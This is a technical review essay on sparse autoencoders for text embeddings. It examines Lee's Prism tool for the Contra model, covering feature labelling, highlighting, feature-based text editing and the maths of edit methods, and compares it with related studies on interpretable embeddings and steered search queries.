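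Nobody has published the same test for Contra. The test would involve giving Contra random weights, embedding the MiniPile sentences again and labelling the features of a new SAE. Sentences with many words in common would probably still have similar embeddings, so features for the numbers 12 and 13 might well appear, and perhaps even one for baking, because texts about baking share a vocabulary. But pooling a sentence into one vector loses some information about individual words, and a random network might lose too much for an SAE to recover them. Heap and colleagues' result is a reason to run this control on embeddings, but it isn't enough to predict the outcome.

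In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies up to October 2026 and came to a similar view of the scores. They treat a label as a hypothesis. Selected examples that activate the feature are weak evidence for the label, correct predictions on unseen activating and non-activating text are moderate evidence, and near misses that separate the feature from similar ones are the strongest evidence. The evidence for Prism's labels falls between weak and moderate, because the score penalises labels that fit non-activating sentences but probably uses no unseen sentences.

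Lamsiyah and colleagues also distinguish a feature's meaning from its role in the model's computation and from its usefulness, and they note that an SAE on pooled embeddings works at a different level from one on tokens. Their distinction helps in judging Prism. To highlight every sentence about the sea, Lee only needs a feature that picks out the right sentences, even if a random network would have supplied one as good. The comparison with a random network matters a great deal, however, for Lee's other claim, that a list of active features shows what the embedding model "sees" in a text.

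### Reading a text as a list of features

In the MLOps talk, Lee entered a paragraph about Taylor Swift into Prism and read out its strongest features, which included lists or series, dates and timestamps, and female pronouns. Each has an obvious source in the paragraph, which lists songs and genres and gives the singer's birthday. None of the features he read out concerns music, so the strongest features are not necessarily the ones a reader would choose for a summary.

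Lee also proposes using features to explain why two embeddings are closer than expected, but gives no worked example. Contra's embeddings have length 1, so the dot product of two of them is their cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness. If the feature directions also have length 1, a baking feature with an activation of 0.4 in one text and 0.3 in the other contributes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the similarity. The rest comes from other shared features, overlaps between different features, the baseline and the SAE's reconstruction error, which could be large.

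Of Lee's working prototypes, a highlighter goes furthest beyond listing features. It splits a passage into sentences, computes the features of each, and colours the sentences according to how strongly a chosen feature is active. Lee demonstrated it on the opening of William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, with features for dialogue, first-person narration, physical movement and negation. *Synthesizer for thought* (2024), Lee's essay on possible interfaces, includes a screenshot of the tool applied to the first paragraph of *Moby-Dick*. The selected feature is number 13,188, "Water-related and Natural Environment Context", and the highlighted sentences are about sailing, the ocean and Manhattan's waterfront. The feature must come from the XL model's dictionary, since the others are too small to include that number. The 0.96 after the label is presumably the label's confidence score, not a measurement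 of this passage. Lee did not count how many sentences the highlighter got right in either book.

Most of the other interfaces in the essay and the talk are proposals. Lee imagines a coloured strip beside the scroll bar of a news article that shows where the opinions and facts are. Another proposed interface, based on music software, has separate tracks for tone, topic and technical depth, so that a writer could adjust each one over the course of a text. Lee also suggests copying the tone of one passage onto another, and a public library where people share features of style as musicians share synthesizer sounds.

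*A notebook for seeing with language models*, a talk Lee gave in July 2024, includes pictures of a notebook that finds documents related to a thought, lists the concepts they share, and lets the user combine several concepts into a new one and plot it over time. Lee calls the pictures "early design explorations", but one of the plots reflects real data. While preparing the talk, Lee found that a group of concepts about large creative collaborations was related to one about interviews with film directors and other creative leaders. Lee gives no figure for the relationship and doesn't describe the document collection.

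### Comparing and searching whole collections

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built and measured some of what Lee had sketched, using features from a different source. They run each document through Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, and use an existing SAE with 65,536 features to read the model's internal state at every token. Their embedding lists each feature's highest activation anywhere in the document. A single token can put a feature on that list, and one can trace the feature back to the token, which Prism's sentence embeddings don't allow.

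To compare two collections, Jiang and colleagues count how many documents in each activate a feature and look for the largest differences. They tested this on film descriptions of known genres and on answers written in known tones. A language model rated the top five features against the true difference, giving 1 for a match and 0.5 for a related idea. The scores averaged 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone. They also compared chatbots and found that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in a question 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. Having a language model read the answers and propose differences cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences on average.

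Jiang and colleagues also looked for features that occur together unexpectedly, the kind of relationship Lee noticed in the notebook. As a test, they hid 10 texts with artificial patterns, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their method recovered the patterns, while a language model given the same texts found them only in some orderings. They also applied the method to the training data of a model called Tulu 3, where it linked mathematical prompts to answers containing "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new prompts and confirmed that the model had learned the phrase and sometimes used it in answers about programming.

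The results for clustering were mixed. Ordinary embeddings grouped solutions to school mathematics problems by content, such as money or travel times. Using only the features related to reasoning grouped them by how they were written, such as their use of "First" and "Then". But these groups were not especially clean. A language model that saw only the group descriptions assigned 55% to 75% of the solutions to the correct group, compared with 42% to 98% for ordinary embeddings.

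In searches for properties such as tone or formatting, the features matched or beat the alternatives on most of six collections. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", the features returned a text that repeated itself, while an ordinary embedding returned a text about loops. The features did best on chatbot answers and similar material, which resembles the SAE's training data. Jiang and colleagues had to rewrite many of the existing labels, and their method still takes more compute than ordinary embeddings.

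## Editing text by changing features

Lee also uses Prism's features to edit text. Changing one feature's activation changes the embedding, which Contra's text decoder then turns into new text. Most of Lee's published examples start from the same two sentences. One describes research into "the future of knowledge representation and creative work", and the other describes software that helps people become "clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers".

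### One edit by three methods

Lee gave this passage a maritime theme with a feature labelled "Nautical terms and situations", and tried three ways of applying it.

In the method called addition, Lee multiplies the feature's direction by a chosen strength and adds the result to the embedding. In SAE intervention, Lee runs the embedding through the SAE encoder, replaces the nautical activation with the wanted value, and runs the activations back through the SAE decoder. Lee then adds the residual, so the edit keeps whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Feature gradients, Lee's own method, starts from the result of addition and adjusts it in small steps. The adjustments are meant to raise the nautical activation while keeping every other feature's activation the same as before the edit.

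The table gives fragments of the three results. The last column counts how many of the original passage's 20 content words reappear.

| Method | Fragments of the edited passage | Words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | "shipboard knowledge and understanding", "navigate faster and more dreamily" | 7 |
| SAE intervention | "navigating under sail assisted by ship work", "help crews become more proficient" | 9 |
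| Feature gradients | "maritime exploration and art", "better thinkers and more prolific swimmers" | 7 |

Lee thought that addition expressed the theme strongly but lost much of the phrasing, that SAE intervention stayed closer to the original, and that feature gradients preserved the most. The word count doesn't support that order. The feature gradients output keeps the shape of the final clause but replaces the software with a ship's crew, whereas the SAE intervention output still mentions software. With only one printed output per method, either ranking could be due to chance.

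After making hundreds of edits, Lee settled on the rule of thumb that addition works best for broad features, such as topic, voice or style, and feature gradients for narrow ones, such as mentioning a particular word or number. Lee guesses that a broad edit benefits from bringing related features along, while a narrow edit doesn't. Lee did not test this rigorously. By this rule, addition should suit the nautical theme, although Lee used that theme to demonstrate feature gradients.

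The edit that most surprised Lee used the feature "Written in French language" at a strength of 2.0. The output is in broken French that includes the English word "theory", and it is about game theory and communication, which are not in the original. Lee was impressed that one direction could capture even this much of a translation, given that Contra was trained mostly on English text. The direction clearly changes the language, but the output's meaning is too far from the original's to count as a translation.

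Lee also combined edits to three features, for historical commentary, baking and the sea. All three themes appear in the resulting text, which mentions "shipwrecks of the Atlantic Ocean", "cake decorations" and "sailing and vanilla". Lee takes this as a sign that edits combine cleanly, but only one of the original text's 20 content words, "research", remains.

### Why SAE intervention reduces to addition

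Let x be the original embedding and x̂ the SAE's copy of it. Let a be the feature's activation, b the value Lee wants instead, and d the feature's direction. Changing a to b changes the SAE decoder's output from x̂ to x̂ + (b − a)d. The residual is x − x̂. Adding it back gives

x̂ + (b − a)d + (x − x̂) = x + (b − a)d.

The SAE's reconstruction cancels out. If the feature was inactive, a is zero and the edited embedding is x + bd, the same result as addition at strength b.

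O'Neill and colleagues point out the same equivalence in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, but their derivation adds the feature to the SAE's copy and leaves out the residual. The version with the residual is also common in work on chat models. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use it in *Steering LLMs?* and credit it to Templeton and colleagues.

Lee expected SAE intervention to give cleaner edits because the SAE has learned to undo some of the interference between features. But the SAE encoder affects the result only through a, the activation it finds for the feature Lee is editing, because the activations of all the other features cancel. When the edited feature is inactive, a is zero, so the encoder can't make the edit cleaner.

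A passage about software and creativity probably doesn't activate the nautical feature, so at equal strength both methods should have given the text decoder the same embedding, but Lee's two outputs differ. The text decoder's random choice of tokens could explain this. In the MLOps talk, Lee reran an edit that turned a paragraph into a question and got "other variations of the same paragraph". The private code could also differ from the description, for instance by using another strength or scaling the direction differently. The published material doesn't show which explanation is right.

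The formula can also remove a feature. Setting the feature's activation to zero gives x − ad, which subtracts as much of the feature as the SAE detected. This can be too little because of shrinkage. In the earlier example, where the true amount was 0.6 and the activation was 0.5, removal would leave 0.1 of the feature. Prism's interface can set features to chosen values, but every edit Lee prints and both live edits in the talk add something, so readers have no example of removing a feature from a sentence.

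### Interference and the strength of an edit

Lee uses two features that often occur together, "Mentions of the US government" and "Discussion of economics", to explain why feature gradients are needed. An embedding model may give them overlapping directions, so strongly increasing the government feature can also bring in economics.

Suppose both directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3. Suppose also that the SAE encoder reads each feature along its own direction and that both features are active, so ReLU doesn't cut off any change. Adding 1.0 of the government direction raises the government reading by 1 and the economics reading by 0.3. To raise only the government reading, we need amounts p of government and q of economics that satisfy

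p + 0.3q = 1

0.3p + q = 0.

The solution is p = 1.099 and q = −0.330, so the edit has to add slightly more of the government direction and subtract some of the economics direction. Under these assumptions, feature gradients would converge to this solution.

In a real SAE, the encoder's rows point in different directions from the features. In one SAE that O'Neill and colleagues trained, the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.57. This difference already suppresses some interference, so feature gradients may have less to correct.

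It is also unclear whether the correction improves the text. If an embedding is a sum of feature directions, adding the government direction doesn't change how much economics it contains, and the extra 0.3 is an error in the SAE encoder's output. Subtracting 0.330 of the economics direction would then remove content that belonged in the sentence. The correction helps only if the text decoder makes the same error as the SAE encoder, which Lee never tested.

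High strengths cause a separate problem because Contra's text decoder rescales every embedding to length 1. If a feature's direction is at right angles to the embedding, adding it at 2.0, the highest strength Lee prints, produces an embedding with a cosine similarity of only 0.447 to the original and 0.894 to the feature's direction. Lee doesn't give the strengths for the stacked edit, but adding three such features at right angles to one another would reduce the similarity to the original to 0.5 at a strength of 1.0 each and to 0.277 at 2.0 each.

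Rescaling also works against feature gradients, because the text decoder rescales after Lee's function has matched the activations. In the example with a strength of 2.0, an unrelated feature that the optimisation had kept at 0.4 would drop to about 0.18, if we ignore the SAE's baseline and thresholds.

### What the code for feature gradients optimises

The function for feature gradients, printed in Lee's appendix, copies a list of activations to use as a fixed target, then calls the addition method to get a starting embedding. At each of 500 steps, it runs the embedding through the SAE encoder, computes the mean squared difference between the resulting activations and the target, and adjusts the embedding to reduce that difference, leaving the SAE's weights fixed. The optimiser is AdamW, a variant of Adam, and its step size falls from 0.001 to zero along a cosine curve.

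The code takes the target from an argument called `original_features`, but Lee writes that the target is the activations "we want". The code comments don't resolve this, because one refers to the features "we want to edit" and another to "our desired feature dictionary". The code that calls the function is private.

Lee may have changed the nautical entry to the value he wanted before passing the list in. The code would then do what the prose describes, and only the name would be misleading.

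If the list instead holds the activations of the unedited passage, the target for the nautical feature is zero or close to it. The function would add the feature and then run 500 optimisation steps to remove every sign of it that the SAE can detect. The unedited embedding would have a perfect score. The optimisation would partly undo the edit, so an output closer to the original wording would be unsurprising.

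The obvious nautical theme in Lee's output doesn't rule this out. Suppose the SAE encoder measures the nautical feature by projecting the embedding onto a unit vector whose cosine similarity with the feature's direction is 0.5. Ignoring thresholds, adding 2.0 of the feature's direction produces a reading of 1.0. The shortest change that cancels this reading moves the embedding back 1.0 along the encoder's vector, which leaves 1.5 of the added 2.0 along the feature's direction. The SAE would no longer detect the feature, but the text decoder might still write about ships. Comparing feature gradients with plain addition at a lower strength would test whether feature gradients do more than weaken the edit.

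### What successful edits prove

Lee argues that the edits are "suggestive evidence" that the SAE found more than correlations or rough clusters, because otherwise changing a feature would not change the text in such a specific way.

The edits show that a direction has a meaningful effect on the output of the text decoder, which played no part in training the SAE. Adding the nautical direction makes the decoder write about ships, which a random direction would be very unlikely to do.

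The centre of a cluster, such as the average embedding of a few hundred sentences about the sea, would probably also push a passage towards ships, without any SAE. Lee had used vector arithmetic on Contra's embeddings to change a text's length or tone before training any SAE. Telling a feature from the centre of a cluster would require making the same edits with both and comparing how much of the original text survives. Lee does not report this comparison, or one with random directions.

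Tests on language models show why these baselines matter. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary SAEs and versions with restricted parts. In one version, each feature's direction started out random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. They then used the SAEs to edit facts in a language model. A successful edit might, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72, the nearly random ones scored 0.73, and SAEs whose directions stayed completely random scored 0.57 to 0.62.

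Learning the directions therefore helped, but a small adjustment to random ones was enough to match full training. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that successful edits alone can't show that an SAE has found a model's real features. Their test is easier to pass than Lee's in one respect, because it involves learning which features to change for each kind of fact. Lee changes a single feature whose label predicts the effect, which is less likely to happen by chance. But Lee chose the printed examples by hand, so nobody knows how often the prediction fails.

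Lee concedes that the method "isn't yet competitive with prompting larger models" for general text editing. Later results for SAEs on chat models are similar. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, uses GPT-4o to rate steered answers for fluency, following the instruction and including the intended concept. It combines the ratings so that a very low one pulls down the whole score. In the original results, simple baselines beat SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen improved the SAE scores considerably by matching features to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, keeping those likely to affect the output, and tuning the strength for each feature. Their scores came close to those for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but remained below those for prompting. Some of the weak results for SAE steering may therefore come from poor labels and badly chosen strengths, both of which could also affect Prism.

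### Steering search instead of text

Edited embeddings can also serve as search queries, and a search engine needs no text decoder. In August 2024, two months after Lee published Prism, O'Neill and colleagues tested this on scientific papers. They used an OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-small, to embed about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 on machine learning, and trained separate top-k SAEs on each field. They concentrated on three sizes:

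| Features | Active per abstract | Error, astrophysics | Error, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 16 | 0.226 | 0.228 |
| 6,144 | 32 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| 9,216 | 64 | 0.118 | 0.124 |

An error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an error of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average embedding. None of the SAEs had dead features at the end of training.

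For the search experiment, they took 50 queries in each field and retrieved the ten papers closest to each query. They then set one of the query's active features to zero, raised an unrelated feature to a value of up to 5, and searched again. A language model compared the two lists and picked, from five options, which features had gone up or down. For comparison, another language model made the same change by rewriting the query in words.

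Stronger edits are easier to spot but move further from the original query, so O'Neill and colleagues compared the methods at equal distances. When the edited query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the original, the judge's accuracy was about 20% higher for SAE edits than for rewriting. This test is more systematic than any in Lee's report, and it includes removing features. But they used only features with very good label scores, and they measured whether the change was recognisable, not whether the new papers were useful. They also edited whole families of related features, such as a broad topic and its subtopics. These edits did better than rewriting only when they lowered the features.

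In their appendix, they tested an iterative method much like feature gradients. It adjusts the activations until decoding and re-encoding them gives the target values, which here explicitly include the edit. Over ten steps, the error fell when they switched a random inactive feature on, but not when they switched an active one off. They did not report whether the method improved search results.

In the abstract, O'Neill and colleagues call their work "one of the first" applications of SAEs to text embeddings, but elsewhere they call it "the first". They cite Prism and describe it in their discussion as using SAEs to edit embeddings and so change the generated text. By their own account, then, Lee had already applied SAEs to text embeddings, so the abstract's wording is the accurate one.

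In July 2026, Shin and Kim reported removing features from queries to E5. They trained their SAE on 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences, and it has 12,288 features, of which 32 are active per sentence. When they set the "Industrial Safety" feature to zero in a query about updated safety guidelines for heavy machinery operators, the top result fell to ninth place and sentences about regulations rose. In three similar examples, they removed jumping from a query about a long-jump record, bridges from one about construction delays, and climate change from one about carbon tax credits. They report no overall score or comparison with another method.

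In the long-jump example, the edit was meant to remove jumping, but a sentence about Mike Powell, the long-jump world record holder, stayed the fourth result, and its similarity to the query rose from 0.8445 to 0.8495. Shin and Kim build the new query from the remaining features without restoring the residual, and their formula leaves out the SAE's baseline. Some of the change in ranking may come from these omissions. Measuring how much requires a comparison with a query rebuilt in the same way with every feature still in place.

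Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features*, compared feature edits with random interventions. They took 2,000 queries whose results had improved after a language model added text to them, and found which SAE features the added text had changed. They combined those features' directions into one vector, weighting each by its average change, and added it to new queries inside the search model. This improved results more consistently than random interventions or adding text. The gains were small, ranging from 0.03 to 1.5 points on a 100-point measure of how well a system ranks its top ten results, across two search models and four benchmarks.
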